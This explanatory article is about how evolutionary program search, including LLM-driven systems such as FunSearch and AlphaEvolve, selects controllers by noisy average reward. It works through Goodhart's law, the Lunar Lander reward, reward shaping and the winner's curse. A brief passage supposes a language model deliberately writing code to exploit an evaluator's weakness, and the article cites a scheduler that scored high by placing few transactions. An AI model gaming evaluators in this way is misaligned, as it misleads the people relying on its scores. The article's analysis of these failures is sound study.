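# Reward exploitation in evolved control programs selected by average episode reward

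## What does it mean to evolve a control program on average reward?

A control program reads measurements from a machine and returns commands to it, many times a second. Engineers can write such a program by hand or train a neural network instead. They can also use evolutionary search, in which a computer generates many candidate programs, runs each in a simulator, keeps the ones that score best and makes altered copies of them, repeating the cycle until it reaches a set limit. The score is usually the candidate's average reward over a handful of simulated runs.

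That average is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the behaviour the designer wants. A formula rarely captures that behaviour completely, so the search may return a program that scores well without producing it. This failure is called reward exploitation. It can happen without any intention to cheat, because the search keeps whatever scores well, and a program with a random error in one line of code sometimes does.

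### Landing a simulated craft

*Lunar Lander* is a simulation in Gymnasium, a public library of standard tests for control methods. At every time step, the simulator gives the control program eight numbers: the craft's horizontal and vertical position, its horizontal and vertical velocity, its angle, its rate of rotation, and a 0 or 1 for each of its two legs showing whether that leg is touching the ground. The program then outputs one of four actions, which are to do nothing or to fire the left, main or right engine.

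A rule that maps observations to actions in this way is called a policy, and it can be short. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), Guo, Li and colleagues evolved a 59-line lander policy. High above the ground, it fires the main engine when the craft falls faster than 1.0 in the simulator's units. The limit drops to 0.5 lower down and to 0.2 just above the surface. Most of the other rules in the printed excerpt correct tilt and sideways drift. Anyone who reads Python can follow the policy, which is much of the appeal of evolving programs instead of training networks. *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies* (2025) presents similarly readable programs for the same lander and for a racing car.

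An episode is one complete run of a policy. The craft starts at the top centre of the screen with a random push, and the episode ends when it crashes, leaves the screen or comes to rest. The craft gains points for being near the landing pad and for moving slowly, and loses points for tilting. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, each frame of main-engine thrust subtracts 0.3, and each frame of side thrust subtracts 0.03. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. The episode reward is the sum of these points, and Gymnasium counts 200 or more as a solution. A designer chose these values, which make the penalty for a crash equal to about 333 frames of main-engine thrust, and a different designer might have chosen a very different ratio.

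Because the opening push is random, a single episode is weak evidence about a policy. The evaluator, the code that runs a candidate and returns its score, therefore runs K episodes and takes the mean:

f(π) = (1/K) Σ R_k, summed over k = 1, …, K

Here π is the policy, R_k is the reward of episode k, and f(π) is the policy's fitness, which the search uses to rank it. A policy that collects 230, 210, −80 and 240 points in four episodes has a fitness of 150, which is not close to its reward in any of them.

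### The loop

Guo and colleagues set out their procedure in ten lines of pseudocode, and most searches of this type share its structure.

1. Create an initial population of candidate policies. Guo and colleagues had a language model write ten.
2. Run each candidate for K episodes. They used K = 10, and they gave the lowest possible fitness to any program that failed to run or returned an invalid action.
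3. Average the episode rewards to get each candidate's fitness.
4. Select parents, with a preference for high fitness.
5. Produce variants of the parents.
6. Let the better variants replace weaker members of the population, then go back to step 2.
7. After the last generation, return the policy with the highest fitness.

Only the fitness passes from the evaluator to the selection step. Two policies with the same average are interchangeable there, even if one lands gently every time and the other alternates between perfect landings and wrecks. (Some searches also show the language model a description of how a candidate failed, which affects the variants it writes but not the ranking.)

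Guo and colleagues define the problem as finding the policy with the highest *expected* reward, the mean over every episode that the simulator could generate. No computer can run all of those, so the formula uses the mean of ten episodes instead, and the loop maximises that.

How much this substitution matters depends on selection pressure, which grows with the number of candidates the search compares. The longest run in *Code Evolution for Control* made about 200 requests to a language model and used roughly a million simulated steps. Runs of this size are one reason researchers work in simulation. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, adds that real-world trials are slow and expensive and can damage the robot or its surroundings.

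### From random edits to language models

Step 5 needs a mutation operator, which turns old programs into new ones. In classical genetic programming, the operator makes a random edit that changes a constant, swaps one expression for another, or splices together parts of two parents. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) points out that such operators work without knowledge of what the code computes. Researchers also have to choose the permitted edits for each problem, and choosing well takes some understanding of what a solution might look like.

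A language model can write the new programs. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, by Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, introduced FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system. FunSearch typically draws two earlier programs from its database, sorts them by score and puts them into a prompt as versions 0 and 1 of the same function. The model writes version 2, and the evaluator scores it. The paper's results took on the order of a million samples from the model.

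FunSearch evolved one function of 10 to 20 lines. Its successor, AlphaEvolve (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025), edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines. Its prompts include earlier programs and their scores, and the model usually replies with replacements for particular passages of code. Thousands of samples are enough. Google has since made the system generally available to its cloud customers, as its engineer Tamulevičius announced, and OpenEvolve is an open-source counterpart. Peng and colleagues give the model even more freedom by letting it write and run its own experiments on a candidate before submitting it for a formal score.

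Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, describe the resulting mutations as "not random character flips" but changes that respect the syntax and draw on the logic of the parent programs. A model trained on a lot of human code produces fewer nonsensical candidates. But the selection step is the same as before. A variant that scores higher survives, whether the gain comes from a better braking rule or a sign error.

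FunSearch and AlphaEvolve also became known for results on problems with unusually good evaluators. One FunSearch task was to build large cap sets, which are sets of points with no three on a line. The evaluator checks that property exactly and returns the size of the set, so the score is nearly the same as the goal. A lander's evaluator is weaker because its score changes with each new batch of random pushes, and because it adds up points without separately checking how the craft earned them.

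### Islands and archives

A search that bred only from its current best program would soon fill up with near-copies of it, and might stall at a mediocre design. Most systems therefore maintain several lineages. FunSearch splits its population into islands that evolve separately. According to the methods section of *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, every four hours it empties the half of the islands whose best programs score lowest, and restarts each one from the best program of a randomly chosen surviving island. Within each island, it groups programs that score identically on every test input, then favours high-scoring groups and the shorter programs within them.

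An archive preserves variety by keeping programs of different types. In the MAP-Elites algorithm, the evaluator reports fitness along with features such as code length. These features define a grid, and each cell holds only the fittest program of its type. A long program with a middling score can therefore survive if no other program of that length beats it. AlphaEvolve's database is inspired by both MAP-Elites and island populations, as is OpenEvolve's. One example OpenEvolve configuration has 500 programs on five islands arranged in a ring, with periodic migration between neighbours.

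Islands and archives change which candidates compete with each other, but the candidates are still compared on the same fitness. A program with an inflated score can therefore take over its archive cell and may go on to seed other islands.

### Goodhart's law

Economists encountered the general problem before programmers did. In a 1975 paper on monetary policy, Charles Goodhart remarked that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin reformulated the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar wording is now "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

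*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) made the idea more precise and distinguished four forms of the law. It considers a goal G, which nobody can act on directly, and a metric M, and examines what happens to G when someone keeps only the states in which M exceeds a threshold. It names evolutionary selection as an important case of this kind of selection.

In regressional Goodhart, the metric equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high metric value also selects for favourable noise. An average lander policy might win a search because its ten episodes happened to begin with gentle pushes. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this form as unavoidable with any inexact metric.

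In extremal Goodhart, selection drives candidates into a region where the metric no longer relates to the goal as it did before. Among clumsy landers, a slower descent probably goes with a safer landing, but a search that rewarded only slow descent would end with a craft that hovers and never lands.

Causal Goodhart occurs when an action changes the metric through a causal path that does not include the goal. Lehman's running example is a cleaning robot with an evolved controller. If fitness counts the messes the robot cleans up, a controller that makes new messes and then cleans them will raise the count and leave the office no cleaner. This example fits the category a little loosely, because Manheim and Garrabrant have in mind an action by the person who relies on the metric, such as a teacher who alters test scores, while here the controller takes the action during an episode.

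Adversarial Goodhart requires another party with goals of its own. A 59-line lander policy has no goals, so the label does not apply to it. The label might apply if a language model aiming for high scores wrote a controller to exploit a weakness it knew of in the evaluator. Even then, one would have to rule out the more mundane possibility that the model hit on the exploit by chance and selection preserved it.

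These forms differ in how much damage further search does. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which over-optimising the metric is merely useless for the goal, from a strong version, in which it does harm. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy between metric and goal, that is, on how often very large errors occur. For a lander, luck in the starting push causes an error of limited size. A simulator fault that awarded thousands of points would be a rare but huge error, and a search that tried enough candidates could find it and rank the program that triggered it above every real landing.

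### Three gaps between the score and the goal

For an evolved controller it helps to ask where the score and the goal come apart, and there are three places to look.

The *sampling gap* is the difference between the measured average f(π) and the true average, which is the mean over all the episodes the simulator could produce. Chance creates this gap for every candidate. Selection then biases the top-ranked candidate's measured average upward, because it is more likely than the others to have had an easy set of episodes.

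The *specification gap* is the difference between the reward and the intended behaviour, and it would remain even if the evaluator could measure the true average exactly. The cleaning robot is an example. Designers tend to discover this gap late. Georgiev and colleagues needed only a few hours, on average, to set up a mathematical problem for AlphaEvolve. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people work with the same system, found that subject experts spent many months uncovering the hidden constraints that guided it toward valid solutions. The problems may not have been equally hard, but these findings suggest that writing a score takes less time than learning what it omits.

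The *implementation gap* is the difference between the reward the designer intended and the evaluator as coded. Even Gymnasium's widely used lander has one. Gymnasium lists as a known bug that the side thrusters shift position on the body as the craft turns, so the torque they produce depends on its orientation. The current version also fixed a fault in the optional wind, which had carried over from one episode to the next and made consecutive episodes statistically dependent. With the wind switched on, this type of error also widens the sampling gap, since ten episodes with related winds provide less information than ten independent ones.

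More computation helps with only one of the three, the sampling gap. Running a thousand episodes per candidate instead of ten would shrink that gap considerably, but the reward may still be the wrong one and the simulator may still have the bug.

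## Does a higher average reward mean the task is done better?

A higher average reward does not reliably mean the task is done better. Guo and colleagues measured their lander policies by average reward and by the share of episodes that succeeded, and a different policy came first on each. Their best evolved program succeeded more often than a neural network built for the same task, but its average reward was 70 points lower.

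### An experiment with two winners

Guo and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o write every program for LunarLander-v3, the current version of Gymnasium's lander. They compared three ways of asking the model for a new program. FunSearch showed it earlier programs sorted by score. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH) rotated through five types of request, such as combining two parents or adjusting a program's constants. EvoEngineer gave the model the most information, including statistics from the parent program's episodes, an analysis of how that program failed, and hints about landing.

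Each strategy made about 45 calls to the model per run, and the results are averages of five runs. A longer EvoEngineer run, EvoEngineer+, made about 200 calls. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a neural network by proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method that repeatedly adjusts the network's weights to favour actions that earned more reward. PPO was allowed about as many simulated steps as EvoEngineer+. An episode counted as a success if it reached Gymnasium's 200-point mark.

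| Method | Average reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | −200 ± 50 | 0% |
| EoH | 6.2 ± 51.2 | 16% |
| FunSearch | 9.1 ± 33.8 | 22% |
| EvoEngineer | 66.6 ± 56.1 | 40% |
| EvoEngineer+ | 143.6 | 70% |
| PPO | 214 ± 27 | 60% |

The ranking is the same in both columns for the first five rows and differs only for the top two policies. If the PPO network had been a candidate in the evolutionary search, the selection step would have chosen it over the program that won.

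Large gaps between averages can also be misleading. Guo and colleagues describe EvoEngineer's lead over the other two strategies as a sevenfold improvement, but a ratio of rewards means little when the scale's zero is arbitrary. Measured from the random policy's −200, EvoEngineer gained 267 points, a little over a quarter more than FunSearch's 209.

### What happened in the failed episodes?

If a policy succeeds in a fraction p of its episodes, and its average reward is S in the successes and F in the failures, its overall average is pS + (1 − p)F. The evolved program's overall average is 143.6, with p equal to 0.7 and S at least 200, so F is at most (143.6 − 0.7 × 200) / 0.3 = 12.

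The true figure is probably much lower, because good landings usually score well above 200. If successes averaged 250 for both policies, the evolved program's failures would have averaged about −105 and PPO's 160. Interpreting these scores requires knowing how the simulator adds up points.

Klimov's *lunar_lander.py*, the source code of the previous version, contains the formula, and Gymnasium lists no change to the reward since then. At each frame the code computes a progress score:

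Φ = −100 × distance from the pad − 100 × speed − 100 × tilt + 10 × legs on the ground

The craft receives the *change* in Φ since the previous frame, minus the cost of fuel. On the final frame, the code replaces this payment with +100 for coming to rest or −100 for crashing or leaving the screen. When the changes are added up, all the intermediate values of Φ cancel:

episode reward = Φ(just before the end) − Φ(start) − fuel ± 100

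The craft starts 1.41 units above the pad, which makes Φ about −141 before the opening push. The push can lower Φ by up to 100 more, because Φ falls as speed rises. When the craft is at rest in the middle of the pad, Φ is +20. A clean landing that uses 30 points of fuel therefore earns about 20 + 141 − 30 + 100 = 231, plus up to 100 for cancelling the speed added by the push.

A crash can score at most 20 + 141 + 100 − 100 = 161, even with the hardest push and no fuel burned, so it can never count as a success. However, a safe landing after a weak push can score only about 150 and count as a failure. This would happen if the craft lost 50 points by coming to rest a quarter of the screen's width from the pad, and another 30 by using 100 extra frames of main-engine thrust.

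An average of −105 in the failed episodes would thus suggest crashes, while 160 would suggest safe landings that were wide of the pad or wasteful. The ± 27 beside PPO's average points the same way, if it is the spread between episodes. A single crash at −100 among ten episodes would have pushed that spread above 100. On this reading, PPO may have landed nearly every time and lost its "successes" to fuel and distance. (If ± 27 is the spread between training runs, it says nothing about crashes. The paper does not specify.)

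Guo and colleagues conclude that the evolved policy has "superior landing success". Their figures do not establish this, because they calculate both success and fitness from the total episode reward. An episode counts as a success if its total reaches 200, so a fault in the reward code would distort both measures. MO-Gymnasium's *MO-Lunar-Lander*, a variant of the same simulator, would allow a more direct test. It returns one number for the landing or crash and separate numbers for progress and fuel, so an evaluator can count landings.

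The paper reports a disagreement between measures but no exploit. Nothing in its results suggests that the evolved program earned points other than by trying to land.

### Equal averages, different risks

A policy that always lands safely can have the same average reward as one that sometimes crashes. Suppose policy A lands safely in every episode but far from the pad and with high fuel use, scoring 150 points each time. Policy B lands neatly in three out of four episodes, scoring 250 points, and crashes in the fourth, scoring −150. Its average is 0.75 × 250 − 0.25 × 150 = 150, the same as policy A's.

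The search would rank A and B equally. A never succeeds or crashes, while B succeeds in 75% of episodes and crashes in 25%. Anyone carrying a passenger would choose A, but neither measure in Guo and colleagues' table would rank it above B.

Average reward also allows fuel savings to offset crashes. Suppose a mutation saves policy B ten points of fuel on every successful landing, which is 33 frames of main-engine thrust, or about two-thirds of a second. B could then crash in 26.8% of its episodes instead of 25% and still average 150, which is roughly one more crash in every 55 episodes. If the crash rate rose by less than that, the search would rank the more dangerous program higher.

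A larger experiment also found that programs with a high average can score poorly on their worst starts. In *Beyond Average Performance*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evolved landers on 35 starting states and tested them on 50 others. Programs from FunSearch averaged 216 points and programs from EoH averaged 201, both above the 200-point mark. On the worst tenth of each method's test starts, FunSearch scored 88 and EoH scored 92, both less than half that mark. EoH's four-point lead there is too small to show which method copes better with hard starts, since each tail contains only five starts and the figures average three runs.

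A score can partly show whether the task was done. In *Multimodal LLM-assisted Evolutionary Search for Programmatic Control Policies*, the lander scores above 1.00 only if it lands successfully from every start, and the excess reflects saved fuel, so saving fuel cannot make up for a failed landing. On the five training starts, the evolved programs averaged 1.090 and PPO averaged 1.032. On ten test starts, PPO led by 0.846 to 0.819, so neither method landed every time. These test scores are also a reason not to read Guo and colleagues' result as evidence that evolved programs land more reliably than neural networks in general.

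### How many episodes lie behind 70% and 60%?

The paper does not give the number of episodes used for the success rates. It was most likely ten, because fitness used ten and ten episodes per policy could produce every percentage in the table. If so, the evolved program succeeded in one more episode than PPO, seven compared with six.

If a policy succeeds in seven of ten episodes, the exact 95% confidence interval for its success rate runs from 35% to 93%. For six successes, it runs from 26% to 88%. A policy with a true success rate of 60% would succeed at least seven times in 38% of ten-episode tests. An experimenter would need about 350 episodes per policy to have an 80% chance of telling a 70% policy from a 60% one.

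Guo and colleagues also do not report scoring the winning program again on fresh episodes. If 143.6 is the fitness that won the search, both it and the 70% are probably too high, for reasons the next section explains. The EvoEngineer+ row has no ± value either, and seems to describe one program from one long run, while the other evolved rows are averages of five runs. The 70-point gap in average reward, which favours PPO, is harder to dismiss as chance than the gap in success rate.

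### Paying for partial progress

Most of the lander's points come from the changes in Φ. Rewards of this kind are called shaped rewards, and designers add them because a reward for the finished task alone gives a search little information about which failed programs came closer to succeeding. If the evaluator gave only +100 for landing and −100 for crashing, the first ten programs might all score −100. Selection would then not favor a program that nearly landed over one that tumbled off the screen.

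Shaped rewards can also lead a learner away from the task. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the standard example, a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a learner for making progress towards a goal on a simulated bicycle. The learner ended up riding in circles, collecting rewards for progress without reaching the goal.

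The following year, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out which shaping payments avoid this problem. A designer chooses any function Φ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. For a move from state s to state s′, the extra payment must be

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. They proved that adding F leaves the set of best policies unchanged. They also proved a qualified converse, that no other type of payment based on single moves is safe in every environment. A different payment may still be harmless in a particular one.

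The proof relies on the same cancellation as in the lander's score. Over an episode of T steps, the discounted payments add up to γᵀΦ(end) − Φ(start). In a task that never ends, the first term shrinks to zero. In a task with episodes, the designer has to set Φ to zero in every final state. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains intuitively that each move subtracts the potential the previous move added, but no move follows the last one to subtract what it added. When Φ is zero in every final state, every policy receives the same total from shaping, −Φ(start), so riding in circles gains nothing.

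### Why the theorem does not protect an unfinished search

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) proves that a shaping term which preserves the best policies for every possible reward also preserves the ranking of all other policies, because it adds the same constant to every policy's score. This matters for evolutionary search, which usually stops at an imperfect policy.

But this is also why such a term is useless to the search described here. A reinforcement learner updates its policy from individual steps, so a reward halfway down can guide it even if the total is the same, but an evolutionary search uses only totals. Adding the same constant to every fitness does not change their ranking, so all the crashed landers are still tied. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) notes that with zero potential at the end, all episodes that miss the goal have the same return.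 Its method therefore keeps non-zero potentials in final states. This may change the best policy, so the method relies on the rest of the procedure to recover the original one. An evolutionary loop that simply returns its top scorer has no step that does this.

Lunar Lander's reward has a similar trade-off. A craft that crashes keeps the reward it earned for progress, so one that crashes gently beside the pad may score 200 points more than one that crashes at high speed far away. This helps the search, because a program that crashes gently often needs only a small edit to land. But because crashing craft keep that reward, average fitness can rise by 200 points without a single landing, and the 1999 guarantee does not apply.

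Even a shaping term that met every condition would preserve only the original reward's ranking of programs, and that ranking can be poor for programs below the best one. Suppose the lander gets no rewards for progress, only ±100 for the outcome and a penalty of 0.3 points per frame of main-engine thrust. A program that never fires an engine and always crashes averages −100. A program that brakes for 300 frames and lands one time in ten averages −80 − 90 = −170, and would have to land 45% of the time to match the first program. The best policy under this reward is still to land with little thrust, which scores about 70, but a search that stopped early would return the program that never fires an engine.

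Copying the formula into a fitness function can also cause a problem, because the theorem assumes discounted rewards, whereas Guo and colleagues' fitness is a plain sum. With γ = 0.99, a craft that hovers where Φ is −100 receives 0.99 × (−100) + 100 = 1 point per frame. These rewards eventually cancel out in a discounted total, but they accumulate in a plain sum. They exceed the main engine's penalty of 0.3 points per frame, so hovering far from the pad increases fitness.

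## Why does the winning program score better than it performs?

The winning program's average reward during the search is usually higher than its true average, because the top-ranked program has probably had easier episodes than the others. This may have happened in Guo and colleagues' search. The size of the error depends on how much rewards vary between episodes, how many episodes each candidate runs, how many candidates compete and how much their true averages differ.

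### Choosing the maximum also chooses luck

Write the measured fitness of candidate i as

f_i = μ_i + e_i

Here μ_i is the candidate's true average, or true fitness, and e_i is the error from running only K episodes. If a program's reward varies between independent episodes with standard deviation s, the error has standard deviation s/√K. This error averages zero for a program picked in advance, but not for the program with the highest f, because a high f can come from a high μ or a high e.

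Suppose that all N candidates are equally good, so the winner's whole lead is luck. If the errors are roughly normal, the largest of them lies on average m(N) standard deviations above zero, where m(N) is 1.54 for ten candidates, 2.75 for 200 and 3.24 for 1,000. The winner then appears better than it is by

m(N) × s/√K

If episode rewards have a standard deviation of s = 100 points and each of 200 candidates runs K = 10 episodes, the error in the winner's score is 2.75 × 31.6, or about 87 points. With K = 100, it is about 27. Increasing the number of candidates from 200 to 1,000 raises the error by only 18%, while running four times as many episodes halves it.

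An s of 100 is low for a lander that sometimes crashes. A policy that scores 250 in 70% of its episodes and −105 in the rest has an s of about 163. If ten such policies each ran ten episodes, the highest-scoring one would succeed in nine episodes on average instead of seven, and its fitness would be about 72 points too high.

### When the candidates do differ

Real candidates are not equally good, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If true fitness is also roughly normal, with a spread of τ between candidates, the genuine part is

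expected true advantage = observed advantage × τ² / (τ² + s²/K)

Both advantages are relative to the average candidate. The fraction is the share of the variance in measured fitness that comes from real differences between candidates. With s = 100 and τ = 30, it is 0.47 at K = 10 and 0.90 at K = 100. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that animal breeders have long used the same relation to predict how much of a selected parent's superiority its offspring will show.

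The formula also shows how to divide a fixed budget. The table applies it to 2,000 episodes, again with s = 100 and τ = 30. It assumes the candidates are independent draws, although the descendants in a real search are not.

| Candidates × episodes each | Winner's measured advantage | Winner's true advantage | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 × 1 | 359 | 30 | 329 |
| 200 × 10 | 120 | 57 | 63 |
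| 100 × 20 | 94 | 60 | 34 |
| 20 × 100 | 59 | 53 | 6 |

The searches in the last three rows find almost equally good programs, but their winning scores overstate performance by amounts that differ tenfold. A designer can therefore get a decent program from a noisy search and still greatly overestimate how well it performs.

The correction matters most late in a search, when the population consists of close relatives of one good program, because τ has shrunk while s has stayed about the same. At τ = 10 and K = 10 the factor is 0.09, so a variant that scores 50 points higher than its siblings is probably about 5 points better.

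A designer can estimate τ² by subtracting s²/K from the variance of a generation's scores. Hu and Tang tested this kind of estimate on language models that rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it leads to more correct answers. With 16 questions in place of episodes, the winners' uncorrected advantages were 5.0 percentage points too high on average. The corrected advantages came within 0.6 points of the true mean, although the estimate from any single run was imprecise.

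### The optimizer's curse

In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) named the problem in decision analysis, where a company might estimate the value of several projects and fund the one with the highest estimate. They showed that the chosen project should be worth less than its estimate on average, even if every estimate is unbiased. With three equally good projects, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error.

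The curse can occur even when the decision maker picks the best option. In an example from a correction by Smith and Winkler (2007), three options have true values one standard deviation apart. The decision maker picks the best one 73% of the time, but the expected disappointment is still 0.54 standard deviations. (The original paper reported 0.22 because of a simulation error.) The disappointment almost disappears only when the true values are about three standard deviations apart.

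They recommend adjusting each estimate with Bayesian methods before comparing it with reality. The formula with τ is a simple case of this. When all candidates have the same K and s, the adjustment pulls every score towards the average by the same proportion. This improves the forecast for the winner but doesn't change the ranking, so the same program still wins.

When the correction factor is zero, selection achieves nothing. *Semantic Synthesis over Brute-Force Search* (2026) describes a case close to this in a search for ways to transform training images. Scores after one round of training had almost no correlation with results after twenty. Brute-force search over thousands of candidates produced the highest average selection score and the lowest average final result. Language models proposed at most 270 candidates and did better. The paper attributes this partly to the smaller number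 of candidates, but the study had no control to separate that effect from the quality of the proposals.

### How large is the gap in evolved controllers?

The most direct measurement comes from *EliteTable* (Farmer, 2026), which ran ten language-model-driven searches on each of six Gymnasium tasks. Each search ranked up to 500 candidates by average reward on the same ten episodes. Farmer then ran each generation's winner on 100 episodes not used in the search. The table gives median scores for five of the tasks. On the sixth, balancing a pole on a cart, the winners had a perfect score from the start.

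| Task | First generation: search | First generation: held-out | Final generation: search | Final generation: held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | −33 | −39 | 258 | 214 |
| Car Racing | 226 | 207 | 775 | 692 |
| Acrobot | −82 | −95 | −75 | −102 |
| Mountain Car | −120 | −119 | −115 | −107 |
| Bipedal Walker | −40 | −39 | −8 | −8 |

On Lunar Lander, the gap between search and held-out scores grew from 6 points to 44. Most of the improvement was still real, since scores rose by 291 points in the search and by 253 on held-out episodes. But only six of the ten final programs averaged 200 or more on held-out episodes, even though the median search score was 258.

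In Acrobot, where the program swings up a two-part pendulum, the search score rose while the held-out score fell. Six of the ten searches ended with a worse program than they had after one generation. That split could easily be due to chance, so it does not establish that further search did harm. Still, the rise in search score came with no improvement on the held-out episodes.

Hu and Tang found that the gap shrinks as the evaluation grows. Their loops' final scores exceeded accuracy on 600 held-out questions by 13 to 20 percentage points when selection used 16 questions, and by 1 to 5 points when it used 256. They also tested GEPA, a program that evolves instructions for language models. When they restarted it from its own best result with 16 validation questions, the reported gains were 25 points on each of two tasks, but the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. As in the late-search case,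 there was little left to improve but as much noise as before.

Held-out episodes from the same simulator do not measure how well a program performs under different conditions. *EoH-S* (2025), a paper on designing heuristics (rules of thumb for problems such as packing and routing), notes that a heuristic with an excellent average on its training problems often fails on problems of another type or size. *MOSAIC* (2026) cites benchmarking by Sim, Renau and Hart that found the same for heuristics that language models evolved. These losses add to the selection error.

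### A lucky elite blocks better programs

Many searches measure a program's fitness only once and store the result. If luck raised the score of an elite, a top program that the search carries over unchanged, the program keeps that inflated score for as long as it survives.

Suppose an elite has a true fitness of 100 and a stored score of 187, as in the 87-point example. A new program with a true fitness of 140 must score above 187 to replace it. At K = 10 the error has a standard deviation of 31.6, so the new program has a 7% chance of doing so. If both programs ran ten fresh episodes, the new one would score higher 81% of the time. Programs that beat an inflated score tend to be lucky too, so the stored score rises faster than the programs improve.

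Farmer's search used this kind of storage, so its best recorded score could never fall. But in each of the ten lander searches, the selected program's held-out score fell at least once from one generation to the next.

Hu and Tang call the blocking effect lock-in and found a pattern consistent with it. They could not show that it did much harm, because few late candidates were clearly better than the incumbent. An incumbent's inflated score also blocks some harmful changes that would pass a fair comparison by chance.

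Each cell in an archive can hold an elite that got there by luck. *A Framework for Automatic Behavior Generation in Multi-Function Swarms* (2020) evolved controllers for groups of robots and sorted them by measured behaviour, such as how much ground they explored. The archive filled 2,937 cells with one evaluation per controller, 1,957 with five and 1,841 with ten. Fitness had no noise here, so the extra thousand cells came from noise in the measured behaviour, which put controllers in the wrong cells.

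### Why heavy-tailed errors are worse

If errors are normally distributed, the factor of 0.47 applies however far ahead the winner is, so a lead of 200 points still implies a true lead of about 95. This no longer holds when errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a very large error falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes how true value changes as selection becomes stricter. It models a score as true value plus an independent error, keeps only the candidates above a threshold, and raises the threshold without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value a sufficiently lighter one, the average true value of the survivors falls back to that of unselected candidates. This happens because a huge sum of heavy-tailed quantities usually comes from one huge term, in this case the error, so an extreme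 score is almost no evidence that the program is good. If the error's tail is light enough, as a normal distribution's is, and true value has no upper bound, the survivors' average true value rises without limit.

Suppose any lander, regardless of skill, has a 1 in 1,000 chance per episode of triggering a simulator fault that adds 5,000 points to its reward. The standard deviation of this bonus is 158 points per episode. Normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation would inflate the best score among 200 equal candidates by about 137 points at K = 10. With the fault, 86% of searches would include a candidate that triggered it, and triggering it once raises a ten-episode average by 500 points, enough to win whatever the candidate's skill.

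Kwa and colleagues doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. The reward models they examined, which score language model output, looked mostly light-tailed. But rare, very large errors do occur in program search. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, audited a scheduling program that scored five times the baseline by placing only 3 of 300 transactions.

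Extreme results can also make a genuine average hard to interpret. In *RLDISCOVER*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) evolved the algorithms that train neural controllers. On a task where a robot arm picks up and places an object, one evolved algorithm scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9 in three training runs. The mean is 964.7, which the paper reports as 141 times the baseline's 6.8, but the median is only 3.9. The algorithm may well occasionally learn the task when the baseline never does, but three runs are too few to estimate how often.

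### Fixed or fresh seeds?

A random seed fixes the chance events in an episode, such as the lander's opening push. An evaluator can run every candidate on the same K seeds or draw new ones.

Testing programs on the same seeds makes comparisons fairer, because no program gets easier pushes than another. If two programs' rewards on the same seeds have correlation ρ, the difference between their averages has variance 2s²(1 − ρ)/K. With s = 100 and K = 10, its standard deviation is 45 points for independent seeds and 20 for shared seeds with ρ = 0.8. An unusually hard set of seeds lowers every score by a similar amount and doesn't change the ranking. Hard search seeds probably explain why Farmer's Mountain Car programs did better on held-out episodes than in the search.

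The disadvantage of reusing seeds is that programs can inherit traits that suit those seeds only by chance. A braking threshold that happens to suit seeds 0 to 9 will suit them again in the next generation, and a later mutation can add another chance fit. The search log doesn't show this, because rerunning the winner on those seeds gives the same score. The growing gap in Farmer's lander searches is consistent with such fitting, but the experiment did not separate it from the luck that comes with trying more candidates.

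With fresh seeds each generation, a child does not inherit its parent's easy episodes. But scores from different generations are then comparable only if the survivors run again on the new seeds.

A common compromise is to change the test cases between generations. McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, evolved chains of small language models that write and repair code. All candidates in a generation faced the same 25 programming problems, and each new generation faced a different set. McAndrews found that fitness from a single evaluation was 5–7% too high and favoured "lucky genomes". The final check used the whole benchmark of 164 problems, including those from the search, so it removed luck in the models' answers but could not detect whether the chains had overfitted to those problems.

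Evidence that redrawing produces better winners is mixed and comes mainly from hyperparameter tuning, the search for good settings of a learning algorithm. *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) found slightly lower error on new data when each candidate had its own random validation data. In theory, the benefit is greatest when candidates are similar and scores are noisy. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found that redrawing slightly increased overfitting to the validation score overall, but strongly reduced it when there was a single validation split. Hu and Tang used new questions in every generation, in one setting with three runs, and saw no improvement in the final result.

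### Re-evaluation, races and a final test

Extra episodes help most when they go to programs that might win. In the earlier search with 200 candidates, ten episodes each and τ = 30, the winner's expected true advantage is about 57 points. Running the ten leaders for 100 new episodes each and choosing by the new scores raises that advantage to about 75 points and reduces the overstatement from 63 points to about 6. Spreading the same 1,000 extra episodes evenly over all 200 candidates would raise the true advantage only to about 62.

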